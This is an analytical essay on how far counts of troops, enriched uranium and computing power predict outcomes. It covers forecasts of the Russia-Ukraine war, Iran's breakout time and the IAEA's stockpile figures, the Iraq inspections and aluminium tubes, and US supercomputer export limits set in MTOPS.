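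Russian forces took about 115,000 square kilometres in less than five weeks and advanced between 3,000 and 7,000 metres a day, according to *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a mid-2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. But Ukrainian troops held up the airborne landing at Hostomel airport for a day, and the airport was too damaged to be much use afterwards. The Russian columns kept to the roads and outran their artillery and supplies, and Ukrainian gunners could concentrate on one unit at a time. Kofman thinks this artillery did more to stop them than the famous Western anti-tank missiles.

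By 25 March the Russians were withdrawing from Kyiv. They had outnumbered the defenders north of the city by 12 to 1, according to The Economist's account of a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. So even a local troop count, which is usually more informative than a national one, would have favoured the side that lost there.

The aircraft ratio, 1,857 to 160, was misleading for a simpler reason. It didn't include Ukraine's ground-based air defence or measure Russia's ability to destroy it. Russian pilots did beat Ukrainian pilots in the air, as expected from the ratio, but their main problem was the ground-based air defence, which had more units than many European countries put together. Most of those units scattered in the hours before the first strikes, and the Russian air force had little practice at finding and hitting moving targets.

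### The case against the analysts

Cohen and O'Brien collected 181 publications and broadcasts, mostly from think tanks and the press, and found remarkable agreement among them. Between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the debate. Almost all specialised in Russia, and they cited and approved of each other's work. They treated war as a large engineering project, in which the side with better equipment and a modern doctrine would carry out its plan.

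The study mainly criticises analysts for applying different standards to the two armies. They took Syria as proof that Russia's forces were ready for a major war, although few Russian ground troops had fought there and Russian pilots had faced little air defence. They mostly dismissed Ukraine's eight years of fighting in the Donbas, its eastern region, where Russia had made no major advance since 2015. They described Ukraine as crippled by corruption but rarely mentioned corruption in the Russian army, and when they did, they usually called it a problem of the past. One magazine article reported that Russian prosecutors had charged 2,800 military officials in a year over thefts of about $90 million. That is about 0.13% of Russian military spending at market exchange rates, which suggests that the prosecutors were missing most of the theft.

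The analysts' least excusable mistake was neglecting Ukraine. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's side, and some of what they missed was easy to count. By 2019 Ukraine had doubled its number of artillery battalions and had the second-largest artillery force in Europe, after Russia's. If Kofman is right about the battle for Kyiv, the size of that force was one of the most important numbers of the war, but even analysts who focused on counting weapons paid it little attention.

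Both men had made an earlier version of this charge in articles in 2022, and Renz (2023) answered it in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*. She argues that politicians, generals and pundits created the image of an unbeatable Russia after the annexation of Crimea took them by surprise. Specialists kept warning that the reforms were incomplete and that logistics, command and morale were still weak. According to Renz, none of the specialists who discussed a full invasion confidently predicted a Russian victory within days or weeks.

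That is hard to reconcile with the quotations in Cohen and O'Brien's study, though the two sides disagree about who counts as an expert and what counts as success. One source quoted in the study said Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine, but asked in the same sentence what kind of operation could bring lasting political gains. An analyst could consistently expect Russia to win the battles but fail to control the country. Renz seems right that specialists knew about the weaknesses, but Cohen and O'Brien also seem right that this knowledge did little to lower the confidence of the forecasts that governments and newspapers heard.

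### A bad plan, padded reports and an unpredictable war

In *Strange Debacle*, a reply to O'Brien, former Pentagon adviser Dougherty (2022) blames much of Russia's failure on its plan. Analysts had used Russia's doctrine, exercises and past operations to predict how it would fight, but the invasion followed none of them and had no single commander. Western analysts had argued for years about Russia's battalion tactical groups, mixed units of about 800 soldiers with their own armour, artillery and air defence. Few expected Russian commanders to send small units into ambushes without that support.

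Kofman largely agrees. The army attacked in five separate groupings and divided its air support among them. Most soldiers learned of the invasion only in the final days, so they had no time to fix their vehicles, and many early armour losses were breakdowns. He thinks how the force was organised and used mattered more than the quality of its soldiers, which is close to Biddle's view of what decides battles. Gilliam and Van Wie (2022) warned that NATO would make a dangerous mistake if it looked at the army's poor performance and ignored the bad decisions behind it.

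Cohen and O'Brien reply that supply problems and exposed columns would have hurt Russia under any plan, and that there is no evidence that the general staff objected to this one. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion* suggests that the generals may have believed in the plan, because it resembled what Russian officers had been writing about modern war for years. Kofman lends this some support, saying that Russian military thinkers had put too much faith in the ability of early precision strikes to paralyse an enemy. The plan may therefore have followed Russian officers' theory of how to win a war even though it broke with Russian doctrine on how to fight a battle.

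With a better plan, Russia would probably have avoided its defeat at Kyiv but still not won the quick victory that analysts expected. Its next campaign is partial evidence for this. In April it concentrated on the Donbas and relied on massed artillery, much as its doctrine prescribes, and it took Mariupol and Sievierodonetsk slowly and with heavy losses. The comparison is imperfect because by then Russia had lost many of its best troops and Western weapons were reaching Ukraine.

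A second reply is that the Russian army did not have the strength it reported. Dougherty mentions widespread falsification of reports, and Kofman shows how large the gap between reported and actual strength could be. Russian units were supposed to be staffed at 70–90% of full strength in peacetime, but they let that level fall over time. Conscripts filled many of the support jobs, and the law barred Russia from using them outside wartime conditions. A brigade of 3,500 to 4,000 could therefore send out only two battalion groups of perhaps 600 soldiers each, about a third of its strength. The invasion force was about 150,000, and about a third were national guards or men mobilised in the occupied Donbas. That leaves around 100,000 regular soldiers, or one in nine of the 900,000 in the table.

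Deception explains only part of this gap. Padded maintenance records could mislead foreign analysts, and quite possibly the Kremlin. But the restriction on conscripts was public, so anyone could have subtracted them from the troop count.

The last reply is that no method predicts combat well. Renz says that morale and leadership change quickly and depend on the situation. Poor morale did not stop Russia in Crimea or Syria, but it mattered a great deal in Ukraine. She also says that specialists can assess an army's strengths and weaknesses, but that this differs from predicting a particular war, whose outcome depends on strategy, chance and the enemy. Kofman adds that some early battles were close. Kyiv was almost undefended when the invasion began, and different Ukrainian decisions in the first days could have changed the result.

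This defence works for forecasters who gave Russia an 80% chance of quick success, since such forecasts should fail one time in five, but it is a poor defence of anyone who was nearly certain. Under log loss, the penalty used earlier to score forecasts of disputes, a failed forecast is penalised 1.6 if it was made at 80% and 4.6 if it was made at 99%. Cohen and O'Brien similarly argue that a real belief in the uncertainty of war should have made the forecasts less certain. Most of the analysts gave no probability, so nobody can score their forecasts properly.

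Dougherty also defends assuming that an enemy is competent, because overestimating an opponent wastes resources while underestimating one can lead to catastrophe. That makes sense for NATO planning its own defence, but it works badly for a government deciding whether to arm Ukraine, where overestimating Russia is the dangerous error. In January 2022, some analysts argued that Western weapons would make no difference because Russia was so strong.

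Some explanations imply that analysts used a bad proxy, and others that Russia failed to convert its resources into fighting power.

| Explanation | Where the fault lies | Could a better count have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts compared total forces, not those Russia could send | Proxy | Yes, largely from public figures |
| Russian units padded their readiness reports | Proxy | Only with inspections or good spies |
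| Aircraft totals left out air defences | Proxy | Yes |
| Russia split its forces and kept the plan from its troops | Conversion | No |
| Corruption, poor supply and rigid command | Conversion | In part |
| Ukraine fought better than analysts expected | Conversion, on the other side | In part, from its artillery and training |

Chance isn't in the table because it limits every forecast, however good the proxy.

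### The long war

According to Kofman, after the first month the war began to resemble earlier large conventional wars, with sieges, prepared defences and heavy attrition. He explains most of what happened next with two quantities, troops and artillery fire. To attack successfully, an army needed an advantage in at least one of them and enough trained officers to coordinate the attack.

Russia was short of soldiers in the summer of 2022, but it advanced while firing around 20,000 shells a day, about 12 for each Ukrainian one. Ukraine had mobilised first, and by September it had enough men to exploit a thinly held front near Kharkiv, where some Russian units were at a quarter of their strength. Russia then called up 300,000 men and its lines held, but it had used up much of its ammunition. Kofman estimates that it averaged 15,000 shells a day in 2022, which would be more than four million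 by the end of the year. Its winter offensive failed because it was short of shells and of units that could attack together. Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 also failed. It had nine Western-equipped brigades but only about as much artillery fire as the defenders.

Kofman concludes that as a war gets longer, material factors "start to become deterministic". His account fits the first two years well, but he wrote it knowing how each battle had ended. It also relies on much more than counts of soldiers and equipment. Experienced Ukrainian units with old equipment did better than new units with Western equipment, and both armies found lost soldiers much easier to replace than lost skill.

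His warning about the future is a fairer test. Writing in the war's third year, he saw Russia gaining an advantage in manpower, equipment and ammunition, and thought Ukraine might have to negotiate from weakness if nobody reversed the trend. Russia did gain ground, taking 3,604 square kilometres in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *CSIS Report* (2026). But these gains were tiny for the resources involved. Russia suffered about 415,000 casualties in 2025, and at that year's pace it would have needed about a century to take the rest of Ukraine.

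In 2026 even these gains stopped. CSIS estimates that Russia had a net loss of about 400 square kilometres in April and May. Its main offensives in the period to June averaged 50 to 90 metres a day, about as slow as the Battle of the Somme in 1916. It was losing 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month, killed, wounded or missing, and recruiting about 27,000. (Some of the wounded return to duty, so the army was not necessarily shrinking by the difference.)

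Russia's monthly casualties in the first half of 2026 were no higher than in 2025, when it was still advancing. CSIS estimates that Russia lost two to three soldiers for each Ukrainian for much of the war, but nearly eight in the first half of 2026. Since Russian losses were roughly flat, Ukrainian losses must have fallen from about 14,000 a month to 4,000. Russia has about three and a half times as many people as Ukraine had before the war. Ukraine was therefore losing a larger share of its population at two or three to one, which favoured Russia in a long war, but at eight to one Russia loses the larger share and the advantage passes to Ukraine.

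CSIS attributes the change largely to drones, which make it deadly to move anywhere within 20 to 40 kilometres of the front. By some estimates, drones cause over 90% of Russian casualties. Ukraine's newer models include the Hornet, a $6,000 attack drone that uses AI to find its target when jamming cuts its signal. Kofman had judged that artillery shells and infantry still mattered more than drones in 2022 and 2023. Industrial capacity remained important in 2026, but an analyst who counted only shells and tanks would have missed much of what factories were now contributing. Ukraine also depended on its allies' money, weapons and technology, which its national totals do not include.

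These estimates are rough, and Ukraine's official figures for Russian losses come from one of the combatants. Two other sources give some independent support for the scale of the losses. CSIS put Russian deaths at 400,000 to 450,000 by June 2026. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast* reports that journalists found nearly 500,000 military deaths in leaked Russian civil records covering the period up to late September.

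By autumn 2026 Russia was losing more soldiers for less territory. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the front, judged that Russia had lost the initiative in much of the theatre. October was Russia's second month in a row of net territorial losses. The Ukrainian news summary *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (Факти ICTV, 2026) reports that Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres in November, while Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russians killed or seriously wounded, the highest monthly figure of the war. ISW calculates this as about 3,424 casualties per square kilometre. The ratio is so high mainly because the net gain was close to zero, and the same calculation for October would give a negative number because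 Russia lost territory that month.

Neither side's front has collapsed. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, estimates an 80–95% chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength. But Russia still holds about 19% of Ukraine, and CSIS considers its war economy strained but not broken. If the fighting stopped on the present lines, a dataset of wars and winners might well record a Russian victory, and the pre-war counts would be scored as a correct prediction.

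Material counts became more useful after the first month, mainly for judging how long each side could continue. Russia had lost 4,030 tanks by June 2025, more than it had in service at the start, and by June 2026 its 1.4 million casualties were more than one and a half times its pre-war active force. A small country could not have taken such losses and kept attacking. Russia's population, stored weapons and factories were therefore good evidence in 2022 that a defeat at Kyiv would not end the war. They helped little in predicting whether Kyiv would fall in March, when Russia had only the soldiers it had already sent, and they never showed how much land Russia could take.

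## Enriched uranium and Iran's distance from a nuclear weapon

Ukraine made up for some of its missing shells with drones, but a country that wants a uranium bomb has no substitute for highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share to under 5% for most power-plant fuel and about 90% for weapons. Enrichment requires specialised plants that few countries have built, and inspectors can weigh the product. Enriched uranium is therefore a bottleneck input, meaning one that is essential, hard to get and measurable by outsiders. Few inputs meet all three conditions, and it is much less clear that computing power does.

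Observers learn the most from a bottleneck input when it is missing. A country can't build a uranium bomb without highly enriched uranium, however good its physicists are, though it could still build a bomb from plutonium, which inspectors track separately. Even with plenty of highly enriched uranium, a country may still be a year away from a weapon, or may not want one.

### Significant quantities and breakout time

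The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, counts material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to 20% or more, that amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency uses the unit to plan inspections, though *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) quotes a common reading of it as the material for one Nagasaki-type bomb. The amount allows for manufacturing losses, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

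Breakout time is how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. It depends on the country's enrichment capacity, how much uranium it has already enriched, and how highly enriched that uranium is. It became the central number in the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement, in which Iran promised six world powers that it would limit its enrichment and accept closer inspection.

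Most of the American estimates below are in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Those from before the agreement are in an older report from the same service.

| Period | Enough material for one bomb | A finished weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 agreement | 2–3 months | up to a year |
| Under the agreement | at least a year | about a year |
| 2022 | as little as a week | about a year |
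| 2023 | | "several months" |
| May 2025 | "probably less than one week" | unclear |

Estimates from outside government were sometimes shorter. International Business Times UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* reports a pre-agreement estimate of 1.0–1.6 months by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The institute assumed that conditions would be ideal and that Iran would use all of its uranium enriched to nearly 20%.

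The agreement raised breakout time to a year by capping Iran's enrichment capacity and limiting its stockpile to 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67%. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. Less than three years later, its breakout time had fallen to about a week.

### A week from the material, a year from the bomb

Between the agreement and 2022, the official breakout estimate fell by a factor of about fifty, but the estimate for a finished weapon stayed at about a year. The reason is that American officials assumed Iran could enrich uranium and do the other work at the same time, so the slower job would set the date:

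$$T_{\text{weapon}} \approx \max(T_{\text{material}},\ T_{\text{other work}})$$

If the other work takes 12 months, Iran needs about 12 months to build a weapon whether the material takes a week, three months or a year. (This is a simplification, since some of the work can't begin until the material is ready.) By the same arithmetic, the 2015 agreement hardly lengthened Iran's shortest path to a weapon, even though it made breakout at least four times as long. An input indicates how far away a capability is only while obtaining it is the slowest step, and by 2022 uranium was no longer the slowest step.

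The other work includes designing the weapon, making its parts and assembling them. The Congressional Research Service cites IAEA reports indicating that Iran does not yet have a viable design. The American estimates cover only the time to build a device that Iran could test, so fitting a warhead to a missile could take longer. These estimates are much less certain than the ones for uranium. In 2022 a State Department official described the one-year figure as the fastest reasonable path, given the knowledge that American agencies believed Iran lacked. A year later General Mark Milley, who had reportedly said that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, gave Congress an estimate of "several months" without explaining his assumptions.

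Iran's leaders also had to decide to build a bomb. American agencies believe that Iran halted its weapons programme in late 2003. In 2025 they still assessed that it was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme. Yet Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to produce enough material for a bomb, had been about a week since March 2022, so it did not predict when Iran would build one. The agencies' judgement about Iran's intentions was less secure than it sounds, though. In early 2024 they wrote that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, but they left that sentence out of later assessments.

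The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* objects that breakout time measures technical capacity, not intent, and that people often discuss it without agreeing on what it includes. This is right, but negotiators who knew it still chose breakout time, most likely because it measures how long outsiders have to act. Enrichment took place in large plants that inspectors visited, while a small team can design a weapon in ordinary buildings. Once Iran had enriched enough uranium for a weapon, it could have moved the material somewhere secret. If it had already completed the other work in secret, breakout time would have been nearly all the warning outsiders got.

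For that purpose, the drop in breakout time from a year to a week was very important. The IAEA's guideline is to check highly enriched uranium once a month, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. With a breakout time of a week, Iran could in principle have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb between two checks. In practice, inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

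### What breakout time left out

The one-year estimate, the most quoted number in the debate, assumed that Iran would use the plants it had declared to the IAEA. American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, because inspectors would almost certainly notice any misuse of the declared plants. Focusing on the declared plants still made some sense, because close monitoring of them forces a country that wants to cheat to build a hidden one, which is slower and riskier. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran did so.

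A hidden plant would need centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped giving inspectors access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and removed their monitoring equipment in June 2022. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency will not be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran has made. So for three years before the strikes, inspectors knew the size of Iran's uranium stock very precisely, but not how many centrifuges it might have outside the declared plants.

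Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges also meant that the same uranium stockpile and permitted machines would have given it a shorter breakout time than before. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* points out that Iran could dilute or export its uranium and remove its centrifuges, but would keep what it had learned from running advanced models. State Department officials therefore said that breakout time would have stayed below a year even if Iran had returned to all the 2015 limits.

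In April 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Threat Geiger Counter* (2025) gave Iran 157 points out of 180, the sum of six equally weighted scores. Breakout time contributed 30 points, apparently the maximum, so an even shorter breakout time could not have raised the total. Hostile rhetoric contributed 29. As with CINC, the equal weights are hard to justify, because it is hard to believe that angry speeches added almost as much danger as being days away from having enough material for a bomb.

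### The stockpile on 13 June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA later estimated what Iran had on that day:

| Material | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Enriched up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Enriched up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

The total weight of Iran's enriched uranium is a poor guide to the danger, because the 60% uranium makes up less than 5% of it but is a short technical step from weapons grade. The 60% uranium contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which is the source of newspapers' figure of about ten bombs. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also used the ten-bomb figure but said it doesn't mean Iran has a weapon.

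The agency made this estimate by combining its own checks with Iranian declarations and the plants' past operating records. But a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% uranium, or 98% of the estimate. Few of the other measures in this report are nearly as accurate.

### Seventeen months without a count

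On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing Iran, and they have never seen the plant. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran allowed visits to some undamaged sites that autumn, but in November it cancelled the agreement that was supposed to bring inspectors back. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power plant.

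The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, so its capacity to enrich almost certainly fell. They also ended the measurement of its uranium stockpile. In June 2026 the IAEA wrote that it could not provide any information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts". It had previously been unsure about 8 kilograms of the 60% uranium, and was now unsure about all 440.9 kilograms. News reports still quote the 440.9 figure, although it describes the stockpile on a single day in June 2025.

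There is some indirect evidence about the state of Iran's 60% enriched uranium. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western governments believed in early 2026 that most of it was intact. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials have both said that Iran has not resumed enrichment. The agency has also seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The vehicles might have been moving the uranium, guarding it or repairing a road, and satellite images can't show how much uranium is there.

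In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran says inspectors can return to its nuclear sites only after the war has ended for good.

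Nobody outside Iran can calculate a breakout time, because outsiders don't know how much uranium Iran can reach or how many of its centrifuges still work. If the uranium is buried and the centrifuges are wrecked, Iran is much further from a bomb than it was in May 2025. It could be quite close if it has recovered some of the uranium and has a small working plant. Grossi wrote in November that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. He was not accusing Iran of doing so, since the agency doesn't know whether it did.

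When observers can't see the uranium, they look at other evidence. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) reports that in late November the Institute for Science and International Security drew attention to a fortified complex that Iran is building unusually fast inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute was careful to say that the complex's purpose was unclear, that it might be for missiles, and that a nuclear purpose could not be excluded, but the same could be said of almost any large tunnel in Iran.

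### Iraq before 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) explains that at the Tuwaitha research centre they saw only the declared facilities, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. American analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated programme, so in November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s.

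After the war, inspectors with much wider powers found several secret enrichment programmes and a weapon design project. Iraq also admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that one plant had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb.

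The inspectors' count of Iraq's declared nuclear material was accurate. After the war they quickly found most of that material, including irradiated fuel that Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. Iraq had also planned a crash programme to use its declared reactor fuel for a weapon, but the IAEA later concluded that Iraq had not diverted any of the fuel and that doing so would have been readily detectable. The count did not cover the rest of the country, however, and inspectors who find nothing can rule out a bomb only if they can look everywhere.

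Iraq had also used an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned after the 1940s and some later commentators dismissed as obsolete. The bottleneck is the enriched uranium, which more than one kind of machine can produce, so an analyst who watches for only one kind can miss another.

The IAEA responded to Iraq's undeclared nuclear program with the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and places. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. The agency therefore could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material, even while it was still measuring the declared stock.

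### The aluminium tubes

The surprise of 1991 made American analysts much more suspicious of Iraq. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, it influenced their assessments for years. The IAEA reported that inspectors had dismantled Iraq's nuclear weapons programme by the time they left in December 1998. American analysts had estimated in 1997 that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether it had already started. Such an estimate is of little use without a start date, and analysts were less likely to find one after the inspectors left.

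In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies concluded, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. They found "compelling evidence" in Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. Their other reasons, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, were purchases of magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, efforts to rebuild a skilled workforce, and activity at suspect sites. None of this evidence was a measurement of enriched uranium. Some specialists disagreed at the time, including those at the Department of Energy who thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets.

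The specialists were right. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes and that Iraq's enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991.

The WMD Commission thinks that analysts asked whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and so set aside evidence that they suited rockets better. It is more useful to ask how much more likely the purchase was if Iraq had a nuclear programme than if it didn't. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the programme exists. The analyst also thinks there is a 90% chance that Iraq would buy such tubes if it has the programme, and an 80% chance if it only wants rockets. The purchase should then raise the analyst's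 estimate that the programme exists from 30% to about 33%. If there were only a 10% chance that Iraq would buy such tubes for rockets alone, the same purchase should raise the estimate to about 79%.

Indirect evidence can be strong when the innocent explanation fits it poorly. In 1991 inspectors noticed that Tarmiya, a site where Iraq claimed to make transformers, had a far larger electricity supply than that work would need. It was an enrichment plant. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and they fitted that use almost perfectly, but analysts dismissed the statement as a cover story. If analysts count both a confession and a denial as evidence of a weapons programme, neither is strong evidence.

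IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In January 2003 they told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and the invasion began less than two months later.

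## Computer speed limits in export controls since the 1990s

During the Cold War, fast computers seemed almost as good a bottleneck as enriched uranium. Only a few American and Japanese companies built supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars each. The US government used them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines, and it restricted exports to keep its adversaries from doing the same.

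From 1984 the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest models of computer, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated this rating from a computer's design, without running it. Operations on shorter numbers counted for less, so a 64-bit operation counted as one and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. The rating met most of the needs of a customs rule because it was easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it did not measure how fast a computer would do any particular job.

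The limit was soon out of date. In February 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made the workstations used for the computer effects in *Jurassic Park*, complained to President Clinton that the company's machines exceeded the limit. A year later the government raised it to 1,500 MTOPS and then commissioned a study of whether the controls still made sense.

### The three premises

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, wrote that study at Stanford University for the Commerce and Defense departments. They identified three premises behind the controls:

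1. Some problems of great importance to national security need fast computers, and nobody can solve them well without one.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue those problems.
3. Fast computers have features that allow governments to control who gets them.

Controlling computers makes sense only if someone needs them, an adversary could use them, and they are hard enough to obtain that controls can work.

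Goodman and colleagues used the premises to find a range for the limit. The lower end was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS, because they judged that governments could no longer keep track of computers below that level. The upper end was about 7,000, where they judged that an important group of military uses began. But they expected the lower end to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, so the range would disappear within about two years.

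With this method, an analyst can nearly always find a range, even when there is little left to protect. The top of the range is the first important military use above the uncontrollable level, and some military project will always be running on the fastest computer available. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. They found it increasingly hard to name a use that strongly satisfied all three premises.

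### How much computing weapons designers need

American scientists designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators, which were far less powerful than an ordinary personal computer of the 1990s. Goodman and colleagues thought that more advanced designs needed at least 1,500 MTOPS, but that no computer then on sale was likely to be enough without data from nuclear tests, which designers use to build and correct their models.

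The Department of Energy reached a similar conclusion in June 1998, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office). The department found that a new nuclear state could make do with personal computers, and that China stood to gain the most from faster ones, particularly if a ban stopped it from testing nuclear weapons. A full three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear explosion required about a million MTOPS, 100 times the rating of the fastest American computers sold to China by 1998.

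Test data is therefore an example of the missing complements described at the start. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998, the test data probably made computers of 1,000–4,000 MTOPS more useful to their weapons programmes, although the computers had not changed.

Conventional weapons often needed less computing than their designers used. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior scientists estimated that one rated at 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. The F-22 fighter was a better case for controls, because less powerful computers could not run some of its detailed simulations at all. Even so, its designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, well below any limit in force after 1994.

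Engineers use the fastest computer they can get, so a list of military projects and the computers they ran on overstates the computing speed the projects needed. A slower computer can also do many of the same jobs if its owner is willing to wait. A calculation that takes one day at 28,000 MTOPS takes about four days at 7,000, if it fits in memory. Controls make such jobs slower and more expensive but don't prevent them.

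### Who could use the computers

The Stanford study was also supposed to assess whether countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes. It did not, because the US government had not systematically collected the information. The government raised the limits in January 1996 anyway. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked American security agencies the same question for their 1998 study and received few answers.

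Weapons laboratories wanted the computers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers in violation of American rules (GAO counted 17). In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the institute had to send it back. These cases don't show what the laboratory or the institute could have achieved with the computers.

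Inspections helped little. An inspector can confirm where a computer is but not what its owner uses it for, and China did not allow inspections until 1998. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 checks.

### Limits that followed the market

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Russia, China, India and about 50 others were in the third, where an exporter needed a licence for any computer above these levels:

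| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

(The civilian level also spent six months at 20,000 in 2000.)

A law that took effect in 1998 set a separate notification level of 2,000 MTOPS. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department before selling a faster computer to one of these countries, and the sale needed a licence if another department objected within ten days. The President could raise the notification level, but only after a waiting period. In August 2000 the licence level rose immediately to 28,000 MTOPS, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001.

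The civilian licence level rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at 6,000–12,000 MTOPS, so many would have exceeded the 1996 limit.

Officials based the limits on what manufacturers were about to sell. They chose 28,000 because they expected computers rated at 26,000 to be common by early 2001. They chose 190,000 because the industry told them that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would sell in large numbers in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten companies the government had named was making such a server. Defense Department officials told GAO that the market and what the administration thought it could control, rather than military uses, had determined the new limit.

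GAO objected that the law also required the President to assess the military uses of the newly released computers and their effect on national security, and that his report had hardly done either. The report said that the computers would be of little value to countries without experience using them, but earlier reports had accepted that Russia and China had that experience. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could also meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

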